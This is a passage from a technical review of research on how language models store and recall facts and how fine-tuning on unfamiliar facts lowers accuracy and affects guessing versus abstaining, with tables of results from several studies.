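P(IK) also depends on information in the prompt. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. The increase is reasonable because P(IK) predicts whether the model will answer correctly, but it means that P(IK) reflects stored knowledge only when the prompt contains nothing that helps answer the question.

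*Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) also distinguishes scoring a statement from scoring a question. For each, it compares estimates from the model's internal activity, its token probabilities and its answer when asked how confident it is.

### How many correct answers are enough

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter threshold than SliCK. The researchers gave the base model Llama 2 7B a few solved examples and a quiz question, collected 12 answers, and classed the question as unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They classed a multiple-choice question as unfamiliar if −log P(correct option) was above 0.36, which means the model gave the correct option a probability below about 0.70. A question could therefore be unfamiliar even if the model gave the correct option the highest probability.

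Other tests require the model to recall a fact in response to several questions. Becker and colleagues ask five questions about each claim, partly because a badly written question may give away the answer. Calderon and colleagues ask four, two of which reverse the direction of the fact.

| Test | Questions per fact | Answers to each question | Condition for counting the fact as known |
|---|---|---|---|
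| SliCK | 1 | 170 | at least one correct answer |
| Kang and colleagues, quiz questions | 1 | 12 | at most six wrong answers |
| Becker and colleagues | 5 | 2 | at least two questions get an answer that agrees with the claim, and at most two get one that contradicts it |
| Calderon and colleagues | 4 | 8 | more than half of the answers correct on every question |

Suppose a model gives the right answer to each question 30% of the time and a contradictory one otherwise. SliCK will almost certainly class the fact as known, while the other three tests will usually class it as unknown. A study that uses SliCK's Unknown category therefore examines less familiar demonstrations than one that uses the threshold of six wrong answers. SliCK's intermediate categories capture some of this difference, and they matter when a model trains on them.

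### Scoring claims by their probability

Running a long demonstration through the model once and checking the probability of each token is faster than asking several questions about every claim, but a low probability doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the fact. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) distinguishes uncertainty about which claim comes next, how to word it, and what the fact is. Only the last matters here, and the paper's measure, claim-conditioned probability, is designed to isolate it.

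*Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies this measure to the claims in demonstrations. The method takes the model's most probable alternatives at each token of a claim. A second model classifies each alternative as agreeing with the original text, contradicting it or doing neither. The score is the total probability of the alternatives that agree, divided by the total probability of those that agree or contradict.

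Suppose a demonstration says that a singer was born in 1948. After "born in", the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to "1948", 0.2 to "1951" and 0.5 to "Leeds". The score excludes "Leeds" because a birthplace neither agrees with nor contradicts a birth year, which leaves 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6. The raw probability of 0.3 would have understated the model's confidence in the year.

Becker and colleagues object that the score is sensitive to a claim's wording and position. The text before a claim can also help the model. If the singer's 20th birthday in 1968 comes up earlier in the demonstration, the model can work out the birth year without having stored it.

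### Facts that a model stores but does not produce

All the tests that count correct answers can miss facts that the model has stored but fails to produce. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such facts by testing whether a model can rank right answers above wrong ones. For a given question and method of scoring answers, they define knowledge as

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one) ÷ (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

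Gekhman and colleagues compared scores based on the model's output probabilities, including P(True), with scores from a probe. The probe is a simple classifier that estimates whether an answer is right from the model's internal activity while the model processes the question and answer. They trained the probe on separate questions so that it could not learn the test answers.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its number with a BMW engine. The candidates included two right answers (Volvo and Volvo Buses) and four wrong ones, making eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The model's probabilities ranked the right answer above the wrong one in three of the eight pairs, P(True) did so in five, and the probe in all eight.

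The full experiment covered about 1,700 questions and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if it was missing. K was higher with the probe than with any score based on output probabilities, by 40% on average. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, so a result about hidden knowledge in one model may not hold for another.

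For 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 answers was right. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had never produced it. That figure falls to 7.2% when the model must also have given the answer a probability below 1%. The probe could therefore identify the correct answer to roughly one in seven of the questions that the models never answered correctly. SliCK, with 170 attempts, would probably have classed most of these facts as Unknown. Fine-tuning on them might help a model express what it has stored, which fine-tuning on a fact it lacks cannot do.

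Calderon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without looking inside the models. They found that models that could complete a fact's source text sometimes failed to answer direct questions about the fact. The text, typically about 100 words long, might have helped some models infer the answer, although the researchers chose answers that were hard to guess and did not let the models reason in writing in this test.

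Models recall well-known facts more easily than obscure ones. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and could recall 84.6% of those it had encoded. For the least visited fifth, it had encoded 94.5% of the facts and could recall 63.3% of those. In smaller models, missing facts are a larger part of the problem. The share of facts that Google's Gemma 3 had not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

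A model's recall of a fact also depends on the direction of the question. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text, but 74% when it reversed that order. On multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models. They could recognise the answer, so the link between the two names was present in that direction too. P(True), like multiple choice, tests whether a model accepts an answer it sees, not whether it can supply one, which is a reason to treat it with care.

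### Facts that a model recalls only after reasoning

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether written reasoning helps models answer simple factual questions. It used three models whose reasoning users can switch on or off, so that the parameters stayed the same in both modes. The researchers took up to 100 answers per question in each mode and measured how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised this figure for every model on both sets of 1,000 questions, and nearly doubled it in some cases. Reasoning therefore helped the models give correct answers that they would hardly ever have given without it.

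Most of the questions needed no chain of deductions, so Gekhman and colleagues looked for other explanations for why reasoning helped. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, accuracy on single answers still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one question set and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. The extra computation helps even if the text has no useful content, though beyond a certain length more filler made results worse.

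The content of the reasoning also matters. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning, but with reasoning it listed the kings in order and reached Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues collected related facts from such reasoning, removed any statement that revealed the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. The model then named the king correctly. Across the two question sets, supplying these facts recovered most of the benefit of reasoning.

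The related facts can be false. On one set of questions, 41.4% of final answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Some of this gap arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the final answer. When Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, those with errors in the reasoning were still less likely to end in a correct answer, but the difference was smaller.

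Results from Calderon and colleagues support the view that reasoning mostly retrieves facts the model has stored. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

### Hard cases

A model can seem to know a fact when it has only made a lucky guess from a few options. Kadavath and colleagues give the example of naming a composite number between 1 and 100, where a model that picks at random is right about 75% of the time. SliCK is vulnerable to guessing because one success is enough to class a fact as known. If a model picks at random from 20 plausible countries, at least one of 160 attempts will almost certainly be right.

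The SliCK data fit this concern. Only 5% of the training questions about which country something is in were Unknown, compared with 53% of those about where a person was born. Models probably do know more about countries, and a thing's name often hints at its country, but the country is also easier to guess. In *Inside-Out*, a correct answer appeared among the 1,000 samples for about 44% of questions, but the probe picked one out for only about 24%. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of the correct answers the probe missed were guesses.

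A model may recall a fact in only one wording. SliCK varies the solved examples but not the question, so it would class such a fact as HighlyKnown if it used the right wording, and perhaps as Unknown if it did not. The tests with several questions would not count the fact as known. Such facts may be rare. Calderon and colleagues compared wordings close to the source text with more natural ones in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference. Those tests compared overall performance, so individual facts could still depend on wording, but reversing the question is clearly a bigger obstacle. Whether failing the reversed question should count against a model depends on the demonstration. If the demonstration's question is where a band first played, the model does not need to be able to name the band from the venue.

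Becker and colleagues count a falsehood that a model states consistently as something it knows, although in ordinary usage nobody can know something false. A demonstration that repeats the model's misconception is therefore familiar. One that gives the correct fact is unfamiliar, as it would be if the model had no belief at all. SliCK's Unknown category also combines these two cases. The Qwen model that always gave dark matter's share as 27% would get the same label as one that gave a different figure each time, although only the first has a stable answer that training must overturn. The SliCK study avoided false facts about real people for a similar reason, but its real facts could still contradict what the model had stored.

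A model can recall some facts only after reasoning. For example, it may be able to name the tenth king of Nepal only by first listing the kings. SliCK tests only immediate answers, so it may label such a fact Unknown. Calderon and colleagues put these facts in a separate category, which contains 10–20% of the facts they tested in the strongest models. For fine-tuning, the sensible label depends on the format of the demonstration. If the demonstration includes the list of kings, the model can reach the answer from what it has stored. If it gives only the name, the model has to produce an answer it could not have recalled directly, which may encourage guessing even though the fact is in its parameters.

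## What training on unfamiliar facts does to a model's accuracy

In 2024, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* varied the share of unfamiliar facts in the data used to fine-tune PaLM 2-S. Models that learned many unfamiliar facts became worse at answering questions that the base model could already answer. Experiments on other models have mostly confirmed this, but their results differ on how soon the damage begins.

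### The mixture experiment

EntityQuestions covers 24 relations, or kinds of fact, and the researchers chose 12 of them at random. They removed questions with more than one correct answer and made sure no person, place or work appeared in both the training and test questions. Every training set contained 6,142 examples, with the same proportion of each relation. Only the share of Unknown examples varied, and the other examples came from SliCK's three categories of known facts.

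The researchers trained each model for 50 epochs, or passes through the training set, by which time it reproduced every answer in the set. After each epoch, they measured its accuracy on a separate set of questions. Accuracy usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs. Ending training at that peak is called early stopping. The researchers could compare each model at its peak with the same model after 50 epochs.

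Models trained on more Unknown examples were less accurate on the 10,481 test questions. The gap was small when accuracy peaked and grew with further training, to as much as about 14 percentage points. The conclusions were the same when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) was ten times higher or lower.

When the size of the training set is fixed, adding Unknown examples leaves fewer known ones, which could explain the drop in accuracy by itself. To test this, the researchers deleted the Unknown examples from each set without replacing them and trained new models on what was left. With early stopping, the deletion made almost no difference to accuracy, so the Unknown examples had been neutral up to that point. After 50 epochs, the models trained without Unknown examples were clearly more accurate, and their advantage grew with the number of examples deleted. Without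 Unknown examples, models trained for 50 epochs were only slightly less accurate than those trained for 5 to 10.

### Slow learning and late damage

Early stopping worked because the model learned unfamiliar facts much more slowly than familiar ones. When its performance peaked, it could reproduce most of the known training answers but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones. One likely reason is that a base model already gives a familiar answer a fair probability, so a small adjustment can make it the top choice. *How do language models learn facts?* suggests another reason, which is that a model must first overcome its overconfident wrong predictions about new people. The models in that study lost stored facts during this process, and mixing old facts into the training data only partly prevented the loss.

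Learning speed also varies among facts that a model cannot yet produce. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) trained a model on the identifiers of biomedical terms. The best predictor of which identifiers it learned was latent knowledge, meaning signs that the model already knew an identifier but did not normally produce it.

To relate the damage to what the model had learned, the 2024 study recorded after every epoch how many training answers of each kind the model could reproduce. It then fitted a linear formula to the results from all the training sets:

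accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

*K* is the number of Known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the whole training set, and *U* is the same fraction for Unknown examples. Accuracy is in per cent. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86).

Suppose half the training set is Unknown. When the model has learned all the known examples and none of the Unknown ones, *K* is 0.5 and *U* is 0, and the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6%. Once the model has also learned the Unknown examples, the formula gives 36.4%. In the experiment with this mixture, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8% after 50 epochs. Both of the formula's estimates are more than two points too low, but the predicted drop is the right size. The formula is less accurate when the whole training set is Unknown and the model has learned all of it, predicting 28.6% where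 the model scored 25.8%.

The formula describes a correlation. A model learns more Unknown examples the longer it trains, so other effects of long training could produce the same pattern. The deletion experiment rules out training length alone as the cause, because 50 epochs on known examples did little harm. But a model that is still memorising Unknown answers keeps making large adjustments to its parameters, while one that has learned its whole training set has little left to change. These adjustments might cause the harm, in which case anything equally hard to memorise would have a similar effect.

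### What the drop in accuracy measures

The SliCK study uses test accuracy as a proxy for hallucination. None of the test facts appear in the training data, so if one fine-tuned model scores lower than another, its extra wrong answers must be mostly to questions that the base model could answer. The study counts these errors as hallucinations whether the model has forgotten the fact or still stores it but answers differently.

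This measure counts lost answers, so it cannot show whether a model also becomes more willing to guess about things it does not know. Every demonstration in the mixture experiment gave an answer, so the models had no examples of declining to answer, whatever the share of Unknown facts.

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on between 1 and 3,000 facts it did not know. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones. Before training, the model declined to answer 3,189 of about 21,000 questions, or 15%. It declined 758 after training on one new fact and none after training on ten.

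However, unfamiliar facts may not be the cause. After Pletenev and colleagues trained the model on one new fact together with ten facts it already knew well, it also never declined to answer. So familiar examples seem able to stop a model from abstaining, probably because they consist of direct answers. This fits the argument that a model copies the rate of abstention in its training examples, but gives little support to the claim that unfamiliar facts in particular teach it to guess.

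### Questions of a kind the model did not train on

The best evidence in the SliCK study for a general behaviour comes from questions about seven relations absent from the training data, including who founded an organisation, who wrote a book and who owns something. The researchers excluded five other relations that were too close to the training questions. For example, a person's birthplace might help in answering where that person died.

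Unknown examples lowered accuracy on these relations too, by up to 6 points. The fitted formula had the same form, with coefficients of 3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for Unknown ones, and an R² of 0.95. Training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places can therefore make it less accurate about who founded a company. The study concludes that the model has probably learned to give answers that have no basis in its stored knowledge.

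This reading is reasonable, but general damage to the parameters could produce the same result. The drop in accuracy was also less than half as large as on the training relations, which suggests that much of it is specific to the kind of question. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined this more closely with 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a subject of study and a university. The researchers further pre-trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on biographies of 2,000 of them, then used 1,000 of these people as familiar training examples and the other 1,000 for testing. The remaining 1,000 people, whose biographies were not in that pre-training, supplied the unfamiliar examples.

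They first fine-tuned the model on familiar examples for all four attributes. In each of four further runs, they replaced the examples for one attribute with unfamiliar ones and kept the rest. Accuracy on the replaced attribute, for people in the test set, fell by more than half on average:

| Attribute replaced | Accuracy with familiar examples | Accuracy with unfamiliar examples |
|---|---|---|
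| Birth year | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Death year | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Subject of study | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

Accuracy on the other three attributes fell by at most about 3 points. It fell somewhat more, from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%, on real questions from EntityQuestions, which were not part of the training. The familiar examples for the three attributes therefore probably protected them. Dang and colleagues repeated the experiment with real facts and again found most of the damage in the kind of question with unfamiliar examples. A general habit of answering without a basis should affect all kinds of questions more evenly. Some of the damage does spread, but most of it seems to depend on the kind of question.

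The distribution of unfamiliar examples also matters. When Dang and colleagues replaced only some of the examples for an attribute, accuracy declined gradually until unfamiliar examples dominated, then fell sharply. When they removed all the familiar examples for that attribute, even a few unfamiliar ones did severe damage. A mostly familiar dataset may therefore still do harm if all its examples of one kind of question are unfamiliar.

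### Degrees of familiarity

The SliCK study tested whether a model is most accurate after training only on the facts it knows best. It compared models that were each trained on 6,142 examples from a single category with a model trained on the natural mixture in EntityQuestions, which is 24% HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. The table gives accuracy on all test questions and on the HighlyKnown questions alone.

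| Training examples | All questions, early stopping | All questions, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

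MaybeKnown examples, which the base model answers correctly with some prompts but not others, gave the best results. With early stopping, training on them raised accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions to 69.9%, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown examples, and barely reduced accuracy on HighlyKnown questions. This is likely because a model has little to learn from answers it already gives every time, while MaybeKnown examples train it to produce facts that it recalls unreliably. The natural mixture's peak accuracy was about as high, so a training set may need only some MaybeKnown examples.

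Training on Unknown examples alone was the most damaging. Between the peak and the end of training, accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. The model lost about 1,420 correct answers in the HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown categories and gained about 200 in the other two. Training on WeaklyKnown examples caused similar but milder damage, although the base model can sometimes produce their answers.

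Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found a similar pattern in Meta's Llama models. They took questions about places from the EntityQuestions dataset and sorted them into five groups by how often the base model completed the fact correctly. They then fine-tuned models on 1,920 examples from one group at a time. Accuracy here is the average over five groups of test questions sorted the same way.

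| Correct completions by the base model | Llama 3 8B after training | Llama 3 70B after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 40.8% |
| Up to 25% | 52.7% | 51.0% |
| 25–50% | 57.5% | 54.9% |
| 50–75% | 55.2% | 54.1% |
| Over 75% | 53.9% | 51.8% |

Both models were most accurate after training on facts they could recall between a quarter and half of the time, and least accurate after training on facts they never recalled. Training on never-recalled facts hurt the larger model at least as much as the smaller one. On the test questions it had answered most reliably before training, the larger model scored 72.1% after training on facts it never recalled, compared with 89.8% after training on the facts it recalled most reliably.

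These differences appeared after a single epoch, so even one pass through the data is not always safe. The 2024 study had found Unknown examples to be neutral for the first 5 to 10 epochs, but the difference between the two results may be smaller than it looks. Ye and colleagues adjusted the parameters after every 8 examples, or 240 times in one epoch. The 2024 study adjusted them after every 128 examples, or roughly 240 to 480 times in 5 to 10 epochs. The comparisons also differ, since Ye and colleagues compared different groups of facts and did not test whether removing the unfamiliar ones from a mixture would help.

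Ye and colleagues also found that accuracy peaked at 240 training examples, whichever group the examples came from, and that more examples often made the model worse. An earlier study, *60 Data Points are Sufficient to Fine-Tune LLMs for Question-Answering* (2024), found that 60 were enough. Both results suggest that fine-tuning for short factual questions mostly teaches a model how to answer, which takes few examples.

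### Training in stages

Facts can change category as a model trains, so a fact that was unsuitable at first may become suitable later. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore fine-tuned Qwen2 7B and Llama 3 8B on MaybeKnown facts, sorted all the training facts again with the fine-tuned model, and trained on those that were now MaybeKnown. To limit forgetting, they also included 20% of the facts that were now HighlyKnown.

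The first stage improved the models' recall of some facts that they had not trained on. For Qwen2, 7,980 of the 25,986 WeaklyKnown facts moved up to MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown, as did 2,459 of the 71,855 Unknown ones. The test relies on random samples, so some facts would move up by chance, but fewer did when an unchanged model was tested twice. Most of the WeaklyKnown facts that became MaybeKnown shared a person, place or work with a fact in the training data. The first stage also worsened recall of other facts. Of the 34,426 HighlyKnown facts, 3,192 dropped to WeaklyKnown or Unknown, while none dropped that far when the model was retested without training.

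The second stage raised Qwen2's test accuracy from 32.98% to 33.80% and Llama 3's from 39.16% to 39.59%. A further round for Qwen2 added nothing. Li and colleagues say that the method increases the knowledge acquired by 24%, because the second stage added 3,732 facts to the HighlyKnown category after the first had added 15,533. The total number of HighlyKnown facts rose by 7.5%. They also report the highest test accuracy reached at any point in training, which probably overstates the results of both stages. Gains of less than one percentage point are therefore weak evidence that the second stage is worthwhile.

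Li and colleagues also found that longer training can reduce accuracy even when every example is MaybeKnown. When they trained Qwen2 on only these examples for 25 epochs, its accuracy fell from a peak of about 33% to 30.5%. In the 2024 study, PaLM 2-S lost only 0.4 points when trained on MaybeKnown examples for 50 epochs. Li and colleagues used LoRA and a different learning rate, either of which might explain the difference.

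### Facts that a model has seen but stores poorly

In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) showed that fine-tuning on facts a model has learned but stores only weakly can reduce its accuracy, much as fine-tuning on facts it never learned can. They pre-trained a small model on artificial facts, some of which it saw far more often than others. By the end, it could recall all of them in their original form. Yet fine-tuning it on question-and-answer versions of the common facts gave about 10% better accuracy than fine-tuning it on the rare ones. The gap shrank with more pre-training and largely closed when all facts were about equally common.

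They then tested Llama 7B on real questions about people's occupations, athletes' sports and the countries where things are located. The only answers in both training sets were actor, soccer and USA. One set covered well-known subjects, such as Chrysler, and the other covered obscure ones. None of the test questions had these answers, so a model could not do well by repeating them. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on the well-known subjects and 37.4% after training on the obscure ones. The two sets were equally true and had the same answers, so the subjects' familiarity is the most likely cause of the difference.

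Ghosal and colleagues explain the result through attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to a model's next prediction. One training question is about the occupation of Edwin Wallock, an obscure actor. If the model has stored the fact, it can retrieve the answer using his name. It can also use the word "occupation" to predict a common job. Training strengthens whichever method better predicts the answer in the training example.

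They proved this for a simplified model with a single layer. Let *s* measure how much the name helps to predict the correct answer, beyond what the model already predicts, and let *p* measure the same for the wording of the question. A training step then changes the model's attention to the name in proportion to

*s* − *p*

If the model stores the fact well, *s* is larger than *p*, and attention to the name increases. If it stores the fact poorly, *s* is smaller, and attention shifts to the wording. All questions of the same kind share this wording, so the shift affects every name that appears in them. After many training steps like this, the model may answer "actor" even for someone whose real occupation, which it has stored, is different.

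According to the proof, the model gets the question wrong once its attention to the name falls to *d* ÷ *S* or below, where *S* is how strongly the name points to the right answer and *d* is a constant. For a fact stored twice as strongly, this threshold is half as high. In this account, the fact stays in the parameters, but the model stops using it.

The theory predicts that training on obscure facts reduces accuracy most on other obscure facts, because those have the lowest *S*. The results on Llama matched this prediction. The two training sets gave similar results on the most popular fifth of test questions, and the gap widened as less popular questions were added. After training on obscure subjects, the model also paid less attention to the names in the questions.

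Dang and colleagues found the same link between accuracy and attention to names. To test whether one caused the other, they added a penalty to the loss that discouraged changes in the output of the model's attention layers. The penalty greatly reduced the drop in accuracy, both on the attribute with unfamiliar examples and on the real questions from EntityQuestions, which is good evidence that changes in attention contribute to the drop. However, attention to names on the real questions fell further with the penalty than without it, even though accuracy was higher. Attention to names therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and the interference that Kaplan and colleagues propose may also contribute.

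### Wrong answers that the model already believed

Familiarity can matter more than truth. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, fine-tuned four base models, three versions of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, on multiple-choice questions about medicine, history, engineering and law. For each model they built three training sets of equal size:

- familiar: questions that the base model answered correctly, with the correct answers
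- unfamiliar: questions that it answered wrongly, with the correct answers
- self-consistent: the same questions as in the unfamiliar set, with the model's own wrong answers

On new questions from the same source, training on the familiar set gave an average accuracy 11.3 points higher than training on the unfamiliar set. The familiar questions may have been easier or clearer, so this comparison alone is not conclusive. The self-consistent set removes that problem by using the same questions as the unfamiliar set. Although all its answers were wrong, training on it gave higher average accuracy than training on the unfamiliar set, by 5.3 points on new questions from the same source, 9.8 points on other questions in the same field, and 7.0 points on questions from other fields.

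The harm may be partly due to how Ren and colleagues chose the questions. In the unfamiliar set, the correct option was never the base model's preferred one. A model could therefore reduce its loss by learning to avoid its first choice, which would ruin its accuracy on questions it knew. Some results are consistent with this explanation. Mistral's accuracy on other history questions was 67.7% after training on the familiar set but 29.4% after training on the unfamiliar one, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Open questions are less prone to this problem because they do not offer a short list of alternatives.

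In a further experiment, Ren and colleagues expanded the prompts in the unfamiliar set to include the facts needed for each answer. Average accuracy for three of the models rose from 35.6% to 42.8%. The models no longer had to supply the missing facts from their parameters, so the result supports the view that the harm comes from the gap between the demonstrations and the models' stored knowledge.

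Ren and colleagues also mixed the unfamiliar and self-consistent sets in different proportions, and training on a mixture usually gave higher accuracy than training on either set alone. They suggest that training only on answers the model already believed makes it too certain, whereas a mixture keeps its probabilities closer to those of the base model. In Mistral and the 13-billion-parameter Llama, accuracy was higher when fine-tuning had changed the model's ranking of the options less. In the smallest Llama, this relationship was weak and could have been due to chance.

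### Early stopping and filtering

Experiments on models of several families and sizes now support the main finding of the 2024 study. Dang and colleagues confirmed their key results on models with up to 32 billion parameters, and Kaplan and colleagues found damage to HighlyKnown facts in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. There is less support for the study's claim that early stopping avoids the harm. Even when Ghosal and colleagues chose the best stopping point and learning rate for each training set, Llama 7B scored higher on history questions after training on only the half of the data most familiar to it (61.4%) than after training on the full dataset (58.8%). Early stopping is also harder to apply to an assistant that learns many tasks at once, because each task may have a different best stopping point.

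Filtering, or removing unfamiliar examples before training, does not depend on when training ends. In experiments by Ghosal and colleagues, models trained on the most familiar half of the data did at least as well on every test as models trained on the full dataset. Models trained on a random half did only slightly worse than those trained on the most familiar half and much better than those trained on the least familiar half, so a fair number of familiar examples may prevent much of the damage even if some unfamiliar ones remain.

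Adding familiar examples is less reliable than removing unfamiliar ones. Pletenev and colleagues found that when they trained a model on 3,000 new facts, adding ten familiar facts for each new one reduced their measure of forgetting from 0.235 to 0.149, but the model learned only 48% of the new facts instead of 98%. With 500 new facts, the same addition slightly increased forgetting. The order of the examples may partly explain this. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unfamiliar facts and then on a smaller batch of familiar ones, which made up 20% of the data. Its accuracy on the invented people came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts, and was much better than when the same examples were mixed together. Accuracy also improved on kinds of questions that were missing from the final batch, so the model was doing more than relearning particular facts.

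Filtering has two drawbacks. First, deleting unfamiliar questions does not teach a model to abstain. Changing their answers to "I don't know" can, and in the 2024 study this also prevented the late drop in accuracy. Second, deleting a long demonstration because of one unfamiliar claim would discard a good deal of useful material. Nearly all of these experiments avoided this problem by using questions with a single short answer, where an example is either kept or deleted. For longer answers, Becker and colleagues classify and remove individual claims.

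## What a fine-tuned model answers when it does not know

Accuracy scores count a fine-tuned model's wrong answers but do not explain why it gives those particular answers. Kang and colleagues proposed that when a model meets an unfamiliar question, it imitates the answers in its unfamiliar training examples. If they are right, unfamiliar examples do not have to lead to false statements, because developers could decide what a model does when it lacks a fact by changing the answers in those examples.

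### The blind guess

Although a model is slow to learn individual unfamiliar answers, it can lower its loss on all the unfamiliar examples together by learning which answers are common among them. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess" and define it as

P_unf(*y*) = arg min over P(*y*) of Σ L(P(*y*), *s*ᵢ), summed over all (*x*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ) in D_unf

D_unf is the set of unfamiliar examples. Each has a prompt *x*ᵢ and a training signal *s*ᵢ, which in SFT is the demonstrated answer. P(*y*) gives a probability to every possible answer *y*, L is the loss, and "arg min" picks the P(*y*) with the smallest total loss. The guess is blind because P(*y*) does not depend on *x*ᵢ, so the model uses the same probabilities for every question in the set.

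In SFT, a model that has to guess blindly minimizes its loss by giving each answer a probability equal to how often that answer occurs. Suppose the answer is B for 50 of 100 unfamiliar multiple-choice questions and C for the other 50. A model that gives each of the four options a probability of 0.25 has an average loss of log 4, or about 1.39. If it gives B and C 0.5 each, the loss falls to log 2, or about 0.69, although the model has learned nothing about any single question. If all 100 answers were "I don't know", the model could reduce the loss to zero by always giving that answer a probability of 1.

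The hypothesis is that the model learns this guess during fine-tuning and later falls back on it for any unfamiliar question. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, had found similar behaviour in ordinary neural networks, mostly image classifiers. As the inputs became less like the training data, the outputs moved towards a constant, which was often close to the best answer the network could give without seeing the input. This happened across eight datasets, though not with adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead a network. In small image networks, unusual inputs produced signals that shrank from layer to layer, so the output depended mostly on constants in the network.

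The fallback answer in those networks reflected the whole training set. In a language model, it should depend only on the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, because the model can fit the familiar ones individually. The experiments on language models measured only outputs, so they do not show whether the models' internal signals shrink in the same way.

### Changing the answers to unfamiliar questions

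Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions with the options A to D. Half of the training examples were familiar and half unfamiliar. For the first model, the answers in both halves were spread evenly over the four letters. The second model's training data differed only in the unfamiliar half, where 50% of the answers were B and 50% were C.

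On familiar test questions, both models gave the correct letter a high probability. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter. The second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C, whichever letter was correct. A model that fell back on the average of its whole training set would have given B and C only 37.5% each. This supports the claim that the unfamiliar training examples determine the fallback.

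A second experiment used TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself. Kang and colleagues prepared three training sets:

| Answers in the training set | Behaviour as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| Correct answers to all questions | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More and more abstentions |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed at random | No change in the rate of abstention |

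The second model still answered most familiar questions correctly. Kang and colleagues later found the same patterns in Mistral 7B. The random set controls for the number of abstentions, which had differed between the two training sets in Wee and Baghdadi's experiment. Here two models were trained on the same number of abstentions, and only the one whose abstentions were assigned to unfamiliar questions learned to abstain selectively. Several methods for teaching abstention build on this result.

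The random set also had "I don't know" as the answer to some familiar questions, so Kang and colleagues are not quite right that the models differed only in their unfamiliar examples. The result from this set is also what one would expect of any model that imitates its training data well, since nothing about a question helps to predict randomly assigned abstentions.

The experiments show that a model can at least roughly distinguish unfamiliar questions from familiar ones and can learn a separate response to the unfamiliar ones. They are weaker evidence that training on correct but unfamiliar answers makes a model guess more. The first TriviaQA model did guess, but every demonstration it was trained on gave an answer, so a model trained only on familiar questions might have guessed just as often. Kang and colleagues did not train such a model for comparison.

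### How rewards decide between guessing and abstaining

The same formula applies to RL, except that the best blind guess is the response with the highest average reward over the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues compared two reward schemes. Both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one, but the first gave −3 for abstaining and the second gave 0. In the multiple-choice version, the model could abstain by choosing a fifth option, E.

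A model that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so its average reward is

0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75

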